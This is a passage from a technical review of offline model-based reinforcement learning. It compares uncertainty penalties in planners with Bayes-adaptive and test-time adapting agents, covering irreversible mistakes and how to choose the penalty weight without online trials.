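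Van Wolfswinkel also trained models on six datasets that ranged from entirely optimal to entirely random play. The count limit did best when the recorded play was entirely optimal, because the agent could repeat it. Its score dropped sharply on the other datasets, which suggests that the ordinary planner could generalize to states the limit forbade. The ensemble penalty did best on all the other datasets, and it scored highest when 80% of the recorded moves were random. Each result comes from a single trained model per method, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

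### Latent planners without an uncertainty penalty

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, show how a planner behaves when its score contains only progress toward a goal. Their method, Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model (PLDM), encodes the current image and the goal image as latent states. It then uses MPPI to minimize

Σₜ ‖z_goal − ẑₜ‖,

where ẑₜ is the latent state predicted at step t. None of their experiments adds an uncertainty term.

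In one task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach a goal. PLDM succeeded in 79.6% of trials after learning from 3 million good recorded steps, in a dataset where about 35% of runs pass through the door. When Sobal and colleagues used a dataset of the same size in which no run passed through the door, success fell to 34.4%. This drop measures the effect of missing data, not whether a penalty helps or hurts.

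The door task, however, shows a likely drawback of avoiding unfamiliar states. The data cover both rooms but not the passage between them, so every successful run includes an unfamiliar step. A hard limit on unfamiliar steps, if it worked perfectly, would reduce success from 34.4% to zero. A soft penalty might prevent some bad plans while still allowing the crossing, but the experiment doesn't test this. HILP, which trains a policy instead of planning, succeeded every time with either dataset, so crossing the door didn't require recorded examples.

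After training on only five maze layouts, PLDM also succeeded more often than the trained policies on layouts it had never seen, and its advantage grew as the layouts became less similar to the training mazes. A penalty that treated every new layout as unfamiliar could discourage this generalization.

Several planners from 2026 also focus on how to measure progress. According to *Time-to-Goal* (2026), the LeWorldModel planner minimizes the squared latent distance to the goal, summed over the last few predicted states. The paper seeks a replacement that better reflects progress. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) tests the parts of a learned distance on Push-T. Planning with ordinary latent distance succeeded 85.3% of the time with the full training method and 77.3% when training no longer contrasted states from different recordings. The test did not vary an uncertainty penalty.

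*Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) bases its planning cost on the amount of noise in each direction of the latent space, which raised success on two navigation tasks by up to 54.7 percentage points. This noise describes how latent states normally change, so it is closer to aleatoric uncertainty than to uncertainty caused by missing data. We can't infer from this result what a disagreement penalty would do.

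Replanning can obscure the effect of a penalty on the final success rate: if it already repairs many bad plans, preventing them may barely change the result. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a planner for PointMaze succeeded in 91.0% of trials when it could replan and 77.1% when it had to carry out a single plan. On Push-T, replanning made little difference (68.1% versus 67.4%).

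The software from Maes and colleagues would make it fairly simple to run a controlled test of an uncertainty penalty. Its planners only require each world model to supply a cost function, so a researcher could add the penalty there and keep everything else the same. The software can also change colors, shapes, masses and friction, so the researcher could test whether the penalty still helps under unfamiliar conditions.

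### Gains and costs

The table includes MBOP's imitation policy for comparison, although it restricts sampling rather than penalizing uncertainty.

| Study and task | Caution while planning | Effect on performance | Time in unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, Walker, 50,000 steps | Samples near recorded actions | 775 with, 87 without | Not reported |
| Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, Walker2d, random data | Samples near recorded actions | 371 with, 485 without | Not reported |
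| Zhan and colleagues, Walker2d with expert data | Discards uncertain rollouts | Gain with moderate sampling; loss if too strict | Not reported |
| Park and Levine, several robots | Penalizes largest disagreement | Little change for HalfCheetah; generally steadier elsewhere | Not reported |
| van Wolfswinkel, Breakout | Penalizes ensemble disagreement | 10.59 with, 6.28 for one model without; zero if too strong | Not reported |
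| van Wolfswinkel, Breakout | Penalizes dropout spread | 5.61 with, 6.28 without | Not reported |
| van Wolfswinkel, Breakout | Penalizes rarely recorded actions | No gain; zero if too strong | Not reported |
| van Wolfswinkel, Breakout | Bars rarely recorded actions | 9.89 with, 6.28 without | Not reported, but the rule bars rare moves |
| Sobal and colleagues, two rooms | None | No comparison | Not reported |

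Moderate penalties on model disagreement helped in these tests, and very strong ones hurt. But the direct comparisons cover only a few simulated robots and one small game. They mainly test the same planner with and without the penalty, rather than against agents that average over models or adapt as they act, such as NEUBAY and Reflect-then-Plan.

The last column is the larger gap for an agent that has to stay in familiar states. On Push-T, LePlanner's training penalty kept its actions much closer to the data while barely changing its success rate. A planning penalty might also keep actions closer to the data without raising the score, and a higher score might not mean that the actions stayed closer to the data.

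## Comparisons with agents that average over models or adapt

An agent that stays in familiar states never finds out whether unfamiliar ones are better. Critics of uncertainty penalties therefore propose that the agent weight every plausible model by its probability, choose actions using the weighted average, and learn from the results which models are wrong. An agent that can learn as it acts loses a few steps to a poor choice but benefits from a good discovery for the rest of the task.

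### A bandit with one arm missing from the data

Ni and colleagues make this case with a two-armed bandit that lasts 100 pulls. Arm 0 pays one point half the time. The dataset contains only pulls of arm 0, so it gives no evidence of how often arm 1 pays. When they trained an ensemble on these data, the models disagreed roughly ten times as much about arm 1 as about arm 0. An agent that subtracts λ times the disagreement from each reward will therefore choose arm 0 on every pull if λ is large enough. It earns about 50 points however often arm 1 pays, and because it never pulls arm 1, it never finds out whether arm 1 is better.

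The adaptive agent has no penalty. It trains on some models in which arm 1 is better and others in which it is worse, and it remembers its rewards, so it learns to try arm 1 briefly before settling on an arm. Suppose it pulls arm 1 ten times and continues with that arm only if at least six of those pulls give a reward. The expected totals are as follows.

| How often arm 1 pays | Cautious agent | Adaptive agent |
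|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 45 |
| 20% of the time | 50 | 46.8 |
| 80% of the time | 50 | 79.1 |
| Unknown, with every rate equally likely | 50 | 60.2 |

The gain in the last row comes from learning. If every rate is equally likely, arm 1 succeeds half the time on average, so an agent that averaged over the rates but couldn't adjust its choices to results would expect 50 points from either arm. PETS has this limitation within each plan because it scores fixed sequences of actions, which gives an action no credit for what its result would reveal.

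A Bayes-adaptive agent does give that credit. It treats its own belief as part of the state, so a plan can include trying arm 1 and switching back if it pays badly. In the bandit, the belief needs only two counts, the number of pulls n and the number of payments x. An agent that began with every rate equally likely estimates the rate as (x + 1)/(n + 2), so six payments in ten pulls give 58%. In larger problems, the number of beliefs the agent might reach can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, so practical methods must approximate.

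Ni and colleagues also prove that on skewed datasets like this one, the best Bayesian policy can beat the best worst-case policy by a guaranteed margin. This is compatible with the minimax results for cautious methods, which concern the least favorable environment. That environment is the first row of the table, where the cautious policy does better by 5 points.

### NEUBAY on 33 datasets

NEUBAY, the algorithm that Ni and colleagues built on this idea, trains a policy with memory inside an ensemble of 100 world models. Each imagined rollout uses a single model throughout, and the policy has to infer how that model behaves from the states and rewards so far. At deployment, the policy infers how the real environment behaves in the same way. NEUBAY doesn't search over plans, so its results are indirect evidence about planning.

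NEUBAY does not penalize disagreement between models, but it ends a rollout once the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Unlike entering MOReL's HALT state, stopping carries no penalty, because a learned value function estimates the rewards that would have followed. Such estimates tend to be too high, but discounting shrinks their effect in a long rollout. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 points adds 95 points to the predicted return if the rollout stops after 5 steps, and less than 1 point if it stops after 500.

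A stricter limit on uncertainty made the agent more prone to overestimates. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts once disagreement reached the dataset's 90th percentile instead of its maximum, the average score on the D4RL robots fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The value estimates had risen far above the returns the agent earned.

Ni and colleagues describe NEUBAY as competitive with the leading conservative methods. It had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and on three of them the lead was statistically significant. Its averages over whole groups of datasets were lower than those of the best model-based rival in each group:

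- 80.1 compared with 83.6 on the D4RL robots
- 64.7 compared with 73.3 on NeoRL, which uses the same robots but narrower data
- 21.1 compared with 28.1 on tasks for a simulated hand
- 28.8 compared with 64.9 on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze

The results across datasets partly fit the bandit example. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets but only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. It did best on medium-quality data with moderate coverage, where it was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets. The adaptive agent needs data varied enough to learn what the plausible environments look like, so low quality alone does not give it an advantage.

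The most direct comparison adds a disagreement penalty to NEUBAY. The table shows average scores. Disagreement is divided by its average in each dataset so that λ has a similar meaning across datasets. The last two columns leave out tasks where NEUBAY scored zero.

| λ | D4RL robots | NeoRL robots | Simulated hand | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
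| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

Some gains were much larger than these averages. A penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on a Hopper dataset from a partly trained policy, and from 24.5 to 48.2 on one of random Hopper behavior. The best λ differed between datasets. The comparison also favors λ = 0, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings without a penalty.

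Memory mattered less for the walking and running robots than the bandit suggests. A version that saw only the current state scored 75.8 on the D4RL robots and 66.8 on NeoRL, where it slightly outscored the full method. That version can't adapt within an episode, so most of NEUBAY's success on these robots must come from something else. Memory was essential in AntMaze, where the score without it was 1.3.

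### Planning with a belief about the environment

Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect-then-Plan*, use a belief during planning itself. Their planner, RefPlan, improves on a policy that some other method has already trained. At each step it does the following:

1. A network with memory reads the episode so far and produces a bell curve over m, a list of 16 numbers that describes the environment the agent might be in.
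2. The planner draws up to 16 samples of m.
3. The trained policy proposes action sequences of two or four steps, with some added noise.
4. A world model that takes m as an extra input predicts the return R of every sequence under every sample of m.
5. For each sample, the planner averages the sequences with weights exp(κR), as MBOP does. It then averages the results over all the samples.
6. The agent executes the first action, and the network updates the bell curve.

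RefPlan is only partly Bayes-adaptive. Each rollout keeps its m fixed, so the planner updates its belief after acting but doesn't choose actions for the information they would provide. In the bandit, it wouldn't try arm 1 just to learn how often it gives a reward. Step 5 also averages actions, so the combined plan, like the averaged state in Park and Levine's planner, may match none of the samples. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that another sampling method may suit problems with several distinct solutions.

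RefPlan also subtracts a penalty based on how much the predicted returns vary across its ensemble. Jeong and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for this penalty, but never 0. Their main comparison is with LOOP, a planner that also starts from a trained policy and penalizes variance but has no belief about the environment. The results therefore show what a belief adds to a planner that already penalizes variance, but not how an adaptive planner would perform without the penalty.

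RefPlan improved the initial policies' scores by 11.6% on average, and LOOP improved them by 5.3%, across five ways of training those policies and 15 D4RL datasets. Extra computation doesn't explain the difference. When Jeong and colleagues gave LOOP 16 times as many samples, it still scored lower than RefPlan on all six datasets they checked, by 0.1 to 10.4 points.

A belief should be most useful when the agent starts somewhere unfamiliar. To test this, Jeong and colleagues trained policies on good data and then started them in states taken from random behavior. One Walker2d policy's score dropped from 108.9 to 65.0. LOOP raised it to 86.0 and RefPlan to 92.6. RefPlan had the highest score in seven of the nine tests, and LOOP in the other two.

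They also changed HalfCheetah's body or the ground under it after training. The policy in this test, trained with a method called MAPLE, already had a memory and could adapt. The table shows average returns.

| Change | Policy alone | With LOOP | With RefPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled joint | 5,295 | 6,088 | 6,190 |
| Hill | 327 | 950 | 1,224 |
| Gentle slope | 1,087 | 2,363 | 2,435 |
| Steep slope | 2,123 | 3,245 | 6,238 |
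| Uneven field | 1,205 | 2,774 | 3,345 |

In every case except the steep slope, most of the improvement came from planning itself and less came from the belief. Still, the cautious planner without a belief never came first.

### Updating the model during deployment

RefPlan revises its belief but leaves its networks unchanged. AdaJEPA (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) retrains part of the world model while the agent acts. After each executed block of actions, it compares the latent state of the resulting image with the predicted one and updates the last layers of its networks with one gradient step on the five most recent transitions. The update adds 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per replan. AdaJEPA has no uncertainty penalty, and every episode starts from the same pretrained model.

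Adaptation can make up for a lot of missing training data. On PushObj, a version of Push-T with blocks of several shapes, Wang and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 recordings of a single shape. Adaptation raised its success rate on that shape from 28.1% to 60.8%, while a model trained on 16 times as many recordings reached 43.5% without adaptation. The gains were modest when the color of the block or its target changed, perhaps because the model relied on color to tell them apart.

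Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models*, investigated where these gains come from. They reset a simulator to the same state nine times, executed a different block of actions each time, and split the prediction errors into an offset b that all the actions shared and a remainder d that depended on the action. The offset made up 43% to 79% of the squared error on PushObj. It matters because the planner measures distance to a goal g. If z⁺ is the true outcome, the predicted distance is

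‖z⁺ + b + d − g‖ = ‖z⁺ + d − (g − b)‖,

so the planner in effect aims for g − b. If every prediction is 10 centimeters too far right, the agent stops 10 centimeters to the left of its goal.

AdaJEPA mainly corrects this offset. When Niu and colleagues added only the shared part of its correction to the original model, they recovered 91% of the gain in success. A disagreement penalty would help little with such an error, because it can steer the planner from one plan to another but the offset affects all the plans. Comparing a prediction with what happened also exposes errors that every model shares.

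Part of the offset changes from one episode to the next. When Niu and colleagues estimated a shift in one episode and reused it in the next, success was 25.7 points lower than when they estimated it again in each episode, and lower than with no correction. Their method, sft-JEPA, therefore combines two learners. The fast one tracks the offset within an episode and then resets. The slow one makes small updates after each episode, using data from all earlier episodes, and keeps those updates. The table gives success rates in percent.

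| Test | No adaptation | AdaJEPA | sft-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushObj, shapes seen in training | 45.2 | 74.2 | 83.7 |
| PushObj, new shapes | 31.3 | 52.9 | 70.7 |
| PointMaze, new layouts | 54.0 | 56.7 | 74.7 |
| Simulated kitchens | 16.7 | 19.3 | 41.7 |
| Puzzle task, altered robot arm | 13.7 | 30.5 | 51.2 |
| Scene task, altered robot arm | 32.2 | 51.4 | 68.5 |

The slow learner needs many episodes. For one new block shape, the action-dependent part of the error had fallen by only 1% after 10 episodes and by 18% after 100. The agent also keeps failing while it learns. Averaged over all the PushObj shapes, sft-JEPA succeeded in 78.1% of episodes, which means about 33 failures in a run of 150.

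### Planners that favor optimism or exploration

An agent that adapts only to the results of its own actions can get stuck like the cautious agent in the bandit. Its model becomes accurate about what it does and may remain wrong about the actions that would reach the goal. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, counter this by making the model optimistic. Their method, OpTTA, adjusts the world model to reduce

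prediction error on observed transitions + α × predicted cost of the candidate plans.

The first term keeps the model consistent with what the agent has observed, and the second favors models in which the current plans succeed. If this optimism is justified, the agent reaches its goal; otherwise, the failed attempt provides data that correct the model.

Across eight settings with altered images, objects or physics, OpTTA raised success by an average of 13.5 percentage points over an unchanging model, compared with 6.9 points for AdaJEPA. The diagnostics partly support the explanation. In an arm-reaching task, OpTTA's model was more accurate than AdaJEPA's on a successful trajectory the agent had never executed, but on Push-T the two models were similarly accurate. Both methods lowered success in a two-room navigation task, and Mete and colleagues do not identify the reason.

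Mete and colleagues also reversed the sign of the second term, so that the model learned to predict that its plans would fail. On Push-T with darkened images, this version succeeded 32.7% of the time, compared with 44.7% for AdaJEPA and 76.0% for OpTTA. On the reaching task, the three figures were 60.7%, 70.7% and 75.3%. This doesn't test an uncertainty penalty, because reversing the sign makes the model predict worse outcomes for all the candidate plans, whether or not its predictions are uncertain.

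The case for exploration is stronger when the agent cannot see its goal. In *EpicWorldModel*, Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that must find a fridge outside its field of view. A model that predicts a single future will place the fridge where it stood in the training data. EpicWorldModel instead samples several possible futures for each plan, measures their variance, and adds it to the plan's score as a bonus. The robot therefore looks where its predictions vary most. Feng and colleagues report success rates up to 22% higher than those of LeWorldModel.

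Even a robot that has seen thousands of kitchens must turn its camera to find the fridge in this one, so the variance in this example isn't a sign of unfamiliarity. A planner that penalized all variance, as Kim and colleagues' vehicle planner does, would tend to keep the camera on what it already shows. A penalty on ensemble disagreement alone could leave the robot free to look around if the models agreed on the range of places where the fridge might be.

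### Mistakes the agent cannot undo

Defenders of caution reply that an agent can learn from a mistake only if it survives it. Suppose arm 1 of the bandit is known to give a reward 80% of the time, but has a 10% chance of breaking the machine on the first pull and ending all rewards. Pulling it earns 0.9 × 80 = 72 points on average, compared with 50 for arm 0, so an agent that maximizes average return pulls it, and would do so for any chance of breakage below 37.5%. In a benchmark that restarts after every episode, 72 is the better score. But the average omits most of what matters to someone who owns only one machine or could be hurt when it breaks.

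Bayesian averaging can account for breakage only if some of the models predict it and the reward reflects the full harm. An ensemble may contain no model that predicts breakage, unlike Cohen and Hutter's much larger set, and then neither the ensemble's average nor its worst case reflects the danger. A disagreement penalty might still keep the agent away from arm 1, because the models may disagree about it for other reasons. Adaptation comes too late to prevent the breakage, because the model updates only after the agent acts.

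The benchmarks behind these results mostly leave such mistakes out:

- **The original bandit** has none, because both arms remain available after every pull.
- **The D4RL and NeoRL tests** include them within an episode. When Hopper or Walker2d falls, the episode ends and the robot earns nothing more, although the next episode starts with an undamaged robot. HalfCheetah has no such rule, and it was the only robot in RefPlan's tests of changed dynamics.
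- **The tests of AdaJEPA, sft-JEPA and OpTTA** use tasks in which a failed agent runs out of time. A bad push usually leaves the block where another push can reach it, and the simulator resets the scene for the next episode.

Falls are easier to handle in these tests than on a real robot because Ni and colleagues assume that the agent knows the rule that ends an episode, so NEUBAY doesn't have to learn what counts as a fall. The results on robots that can fall don't clearly favor either approach. The penalty helped most on a Hopper dataset, but NEUBAY, which uses no penalty, scored 106.4 on a Walker2d dataset where the previous best was 95.5.

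Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical and recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit adaptation at deployment. Caution can also do permanent harm, as when a rescue robot avoids an unfamiliar corridor and arrives too late. SafeMPC offers a compromise when engineers partly know a system's dynamics, because it explores only those uncertain states from which it can still return. To compare these approaches where mistakes are permanent, researchers could give each agent a single life and measure its total reward and the share of agents that survive. None of these studies ran such a test.

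## Choosing the penalty weight without online trials

If one bad plan can destroy a robot, its designer can't try ten values of λ on it and keep the best. The designer has to choose λ using theory or recorded data, or adjust it carefully once the robot is running. Most research on this problem concerns policies trained in advance, so it is indirect evidence about planners.

### Why λ has no natural value

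When a planner penalizes disagreement about predicted states, λ converts units of disagreement into units of reward. The same λ can therefore have a different effect even when the robot, its data and the dangers around it haven't changed. If an engineer starts recording the robot's position in centimeters instead of meters, disagreement becomes 100 times larger, and so does the penalty. If the reward for delivering a parcel rises from 1 point to 10, the same λ deters the robot only a tenth as much.

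A lower confidence bound on returns, R̄ − λS, avoids the problem of units because R̄ and S are both in points. But the designer still doesn't know how large the true error is relative to S. The convention for computing S can also affect the result. In the five-model example, dividing by K − 1 instead of K when computing S changed the chosen plan at λ = 1.7.

The scale also depends on the uncertainty estimator. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) measured the typical uncertainty two steps into a rollout for models of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and used it as a threshold for cutting rollouts short during model training. An ensemble of five gave a threshold of 0.081. Dropout gave 0.083, 0.179 and 0.385 with 10%, 40% and 80% of the network's units switched off, respectively. On the same robot and dataset, a limit of 0.15 would therefore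 be loose for the ensemble and strict for the strongest dropout.

Rescaling removes part of the problem of choosing a weight. The method in *A Behavior Regularized Implicit Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which has no world model, weights its value estimates by α divided by their average size, so multiplying every reward by 10 has no effect. Someone still has to choose α, which was 10 on every dataset. Even with disagreement divided by its average in each dataset, the best λ for NEUBAY differed between datasets.

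Neither a zero nor an infinite penalty weight is a safe default. Suh and colleagues note that a weight of zero gives ordinary planning with a learned model, while an infinite weight makes the planner ignore reward and stay near the data. This amounts to imitation if an expert produced the data, but if the data came from random actions, the agent stays close to random behavior.

### The circularity of offline evaluation

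An obvious offline method is to run the planner inside the world model with several values of λ and keep the one with the highest predicted return. But no λ can beat zero in this test. Let p₁ be the plan chosen with λ₁ and p₂ the plan chosen from the same candidates with a larger weight, λ₂. With V̂ for predicted return and U for uncertainty, each plan has the best score at its own weight:

V̂(p₁) − λ₁U(p₁) ≥ V̂(p₂) − λ₁U(p₂)

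V̂(p₂) − λ₂U(p₂) ≥ V̂(p₁) − λ₂U(p₁)

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(U(p₁) − U(p₂)) ≥ 0, so p₂ can't be more uncertain than p₁. The first line then implies that V̂(p₁) is at least V̂(p₂). Raising λ therefore never increases the predicted return, even when it prevents a disaster. Judging plans by a penalized return, V̂ − λ₀U, doesn't help, because the best-scoring weight is then λ₀, which the designer already chose.

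Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same difficulty more generally. If a method could judge a policy more accurately than the training algorithm does, the algorithm should use it, and the designer would again have no better way to check the result. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) states that offline learning has no natural validation criterion and that how best to choose settings is an open question.

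A second model trained on held-out recordings only partly removes this circularity. It can expose errors that arose by chance in the first model's training, but neither model has data on situations missing from both sets of recordings.

### How researchers chose the published values

Yu and colleagues chose MOPO's penalty weight λ with test runs in the simulator. For each D4RL dataset, they tried weights of 1 and 5 with rollouts of 1 and 5 steps, and reported the combination with the best final score. They ended up with λ = 1 on eight datasets and 5 on two. On the other two, they used 0.5 and 2, which worked better.

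The penalty's effect varied greatly between tasks. On mixed HalfCheetah data, the average return was 6,406 with the penalty and 6,409 without it. In another task, a four-legged robot had to run at a 30-degree angle after the model learned from recordings of straight running. The returns were 2,531 with the penalty and 19 without it. A designer who tested λ only on the first task might conclude that it has little effect.

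Lu and colleagues later used a single setting for all environments and improved on a method tuned by grid search by 43%. Their automated search then found settings very different from the hand-tuned ones. Swazinna and colleagues list this work among the approaches that become usable when a designer can run a limited number of online tests.

Papers usually report only the best result, which can hide how many tests it took. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) instead estimates the best result a team could expect from a given number of tests. Suppose three settings score 2, 5 and 11 points. A team that tests one at random can expect 6 points on average. A team that tests two can expect 9, because the better of the pair scores 5 in one case out of three and 11 in the other two. A team that tests all three is certain to find the setting that scores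 11.

The table shows the estimates for Hopper, based on published results from the NeoRL benchmark. CQL, which has no world model, lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions.

| Policies tested | Imitation | CQL | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 | 11 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 | 24 |
| 8 | – | 2,391 | 46 |
| 30 | – | 2,832 | 78 |

The benchmark's researchers had tried only three settings for imitation but 30 each for CQL and MOPO. Imitation did best for a team that could run up to four tests, and CQL did best with more. MOPO's expected return rose sevenfold from one test to 30, although it remained far below the others. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that these estimates are of limited use where risk matters, because they count only the best policy. With 30 tests, the estimates would not reflect a car crash caused by one of the other 29 policies.

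### A sweep of λ on a simulated robot

Zymla and colleagues also varied λ. They trained ANYmal's world model on about 6 million recorded simulator steps, trained policies inside that model with a penalty on ensemble disagreement, and then evaluated the policies in the simulator without the penalty.

Without a penalty, the policy earned a higher imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty reduced the uncertainty and narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated reward, but lowered the imagined task reward. This agrees with *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which used the same training method. In that earlier study, a policy trained with a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 or less exploited the model's errors, one trained with λ = 2 or more was too conservative, and λ = 1 worked well.

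A small gap between imagined and simulator returns is not enough reason to choose a large λ. Suppose a policy trained with a weak penalty earns 20 points in imagination and 12 in the simulator, while one trained with a strong penalty earns 9 and 8. The model predicts the second policy's return more accurately, but the first policy performs better. Measuring the gap also requires test runs, so a designer who has only recorded data can't use this method.

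### Theoretical constants and held-out data

MOPO's theorem gives a value for the penalty weight λ without any trials, but that value doesn't determine how heavily a planner should weight the penalty it actually computes. In the theorem, λ multiplies a difference between probabilities, whereas the practical penalty measures predicted spread in units of state and reward. The theorem's value in the earlier example, 99, was roughly 20 to 200 times the values that Yu and colleagues used in practice, but the two aren't directly comparable.

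Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy from data that another policy collected. One such method, fitted Q-evaluation, could compare values of λ for a planner as follows:

1. Set aside some recorded transitions, each with a state s, action a, reward r and next state s′.
2. For one value of λ, run the planner at every s′ to find the action a′ it would take there.
3. Train a network Q until Q(s, a) is close to r + γQ(s′, a′) on these transitions.
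4. Average Q over the recorded starting states and the planner's actions there.
5. Repeat for each λ and keep the one with the highest average.

Step 2 takes about 14 hours with five values of λ, 100,000 transitions and a tenth of a second per plan. The method doesn't rely on the world model's predicted returns, but it has a similar weakness because a planner with a small λ often chooses actions that aren't in the recordings, and Q must then extrapolate.

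Fitted Q-evaluation also has settings that typically require online tuning, according to Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their alternative, TOReL, has two stages. The first chooses the ensemble's settings by minimizing the sum of its squared error on recorded data and its disagreement, both divided by the predicted noise, while keeping the two terms about equal. An error far larger than the disagreement indicates an overconfident ensemble. The second stage trains a policy with each candidate λ, runs each policy inside the ensemble, and picks the λ with the highest median predicted return.

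Fellows and colleagues tested TOReL on 28 tuning tasks for MOPO, MOReL and two methods without world models. On 18 of them, the predicted returns had a strong and statistically significant correlation with the true returns. On ten tasks that allowed a comparison of evaluation methods, TOReL met this standard six times, fitted Q-evaluation four times and the three other methods at most once each. This is useful evidence that offline selection can work, but a designer with one dataset can't tell whether their task resembles the 18 successes or the rest, because computing the correlation requires the true returns.

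TOReL's second stage also resembles the circular test above. If a planner exhaustively searched the same ensemble for the highest average return, no λ would score higher than λ = 0. TOReL uses the median and evaluates policies that are not perfectly optimized, so it can select a larger λ, but the ensemble's errors still influence the choice. Fellows and colleagues accept that the estimates are biased when data are sparse and rely on increased disagreement to reveal the bias.

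Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared several offline selection methods and found that none was clearly best. Picking policies at random was competitive when few online tests were available. Choosing the policy whose actions were closest to the recorded ones often worked reasonably well in two of their environments. For a planner, that rule would tend to lead to a large λ.

### Setting an uncertainty budget

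A designer can also set a limit on uncertainty and let the planner find the λ that meets it. Yu and colleagues use such a budget, δ, in their theorem, which compares the trained policy with the best policy whose model error stays within δ. The budget appears only in the analysis, but a planner could enforce one with the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(U − δ)),

where U is the chosen plan's uncertainty and η is a step size. Suppose δ = 2, η = 0.5 and λ = 1. A plan with an uncertainty of 4 raises λ to 2. If the next plan has an uncertainty of 1, λ falls to 1.5. The planner can repeat this before it acts, so the adjustment costs computing time but no trials.

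The budget removes the dependence on reward units. If every reward becomes ten times larger, the update raises λ until the plan meets the same limit. But the designer now has to choose that limit, δ, which is in units of disagreement and, like λ, has no natural value.

*LiRA* (2024) automatically adjusts a different weight, the one on robustness, while training a policy. The weight started at about 0.5 and moved toward 0 in some states and 1 in others. The states where it was still near 1 at the end were probably those where the robot was losing its balance. The adjustment rule also has a parameter to set, a tolerance ε.

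### Conformal calibration of a threshold

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from held-out data and an allowed rate of false alarms. For example, a designer might have 99 recorded trajectories that were not used to train the models and be willing to reject 10% of familiar trajectories.

1. Give each trajectory a score, such as the largest disagreement at any step when the models predict the results of its recorded actions.
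2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Compute (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, rounding up if the result isn't a whole number.
4. Use the 90th smallest score as the threshold, and reject trajectories that score higher.

If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks among the top ten, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 10%. This probability is an average over possible sets of 99 trajectories. For one particular set, the long-run false-alarm rate would typically differ from 10% by about 3 percentage points.

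The method doesn't depend on units, because multiplying every disagreement by 100 also multiplies the threshold by 100. It works with whole trajectories, whose steps aren't independent. Each trajectory gets a single score, so long plans don't face the repeated checks that make MOPP's threshold so strict.

Calibration does not ensure that the threshold will detect unfamiliar trajectories. If a designer replaced the disagreement score with a random number, the calibrated threshold would still reject about 10% of familiar trajectories, but it would also reject only about 10% of unfamiliar ones. Calibration also would not help on the icy track, where all the models make the same error.

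The false-alarm guarantee also holds only for trajectories like the recorded ones. A planner may evaluate thousands of action sequences that no recorded controller would have produced, so it may reject far more than 10% of them, including useful ones.

The same procedure can set λ for a lower confidence bound. For each held-out trajectory, the designer takes the amount by which the models' mean prediction R̄ exceeds the true return and divides it by S, the standard deviation of their predictions. If the 90th smallest ratio is 3, then R̄ − 3S will be at or below the true return for at least 90% of new trajectories from the same source. The trajectories must be as long as the planner's rollouts, because the correction needed can grow with length, as it did for Singh's robot. The bound may also fail more often for the plans a search selects.

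Zymla and colleagues use a simpler rule: they set their rollout threshold to the median uncertainty at one prediction step over the last ten rounds of warm-up training. They suggest a conformal threshold as an extension. UNISafe, the safety filter of Seo and colleagues, also uses a calibrated threshold.

### Adjusting caution during operation

Swazinna and colleagues leave the choice to an operator. Their method, LION, trains one policy that takes λ as an input along with the state. Its λ has the opposite meaning to a penalty weight: 0 means imitating the old controller, and 1 means pursuing predicted reward without restriction. Training minimizes

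−Σₜ γᵗ[λrₜ − (1 − λ)dₜ],

where rₜ is the lowest reward that any ensemble member predicts and dₜ is the squared distance between the policy's action and the old controller's. Swazinna and colleagues rescale the rewards to a size similar to that of the distances. They draw λ at random during training, mostly near 0 and 1, so that the policy learns both extremes well.

The operator starts at λ = 0, raises it in small steps, and goes back to the previous setting when performance drops. This works only if performance changes smoothly with λ. On 16 datasets from a simulated industrial plant, performance usually rose to a single peak and then fell as λ increased. At its best setting, LION matched or beat the best earlier method on 13 of the datasets.

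MOPO was harder to adjust in this way because policies trained separately with slightly different penalties often behaved very differently. In three examples, an operator who started at a penalty weight of 2.5 and lowered it by 0.1 at a time would have stopped at 2.4 or 2.5. The resulting returns were −107.2, −87.8 and −72.4, compared with −102.4, −70.8 and −58.9 for LION.

An operator can already adjust a planner's λ during operation, because changing it requires no retraining. But adjusting λ can change the chosen plan abruptly, as at the switching points in the five-model example. Starting with a very large penalty is safe only if a competent controller produced the data. Each adjustment is still a trial on the real system, although a small one that begins from known behavior. If an action's effects take time to appear, the operator may notice a problem too late. *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation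 in Offline RL* (2023) builds on LION to adapt the trade-off automatically.

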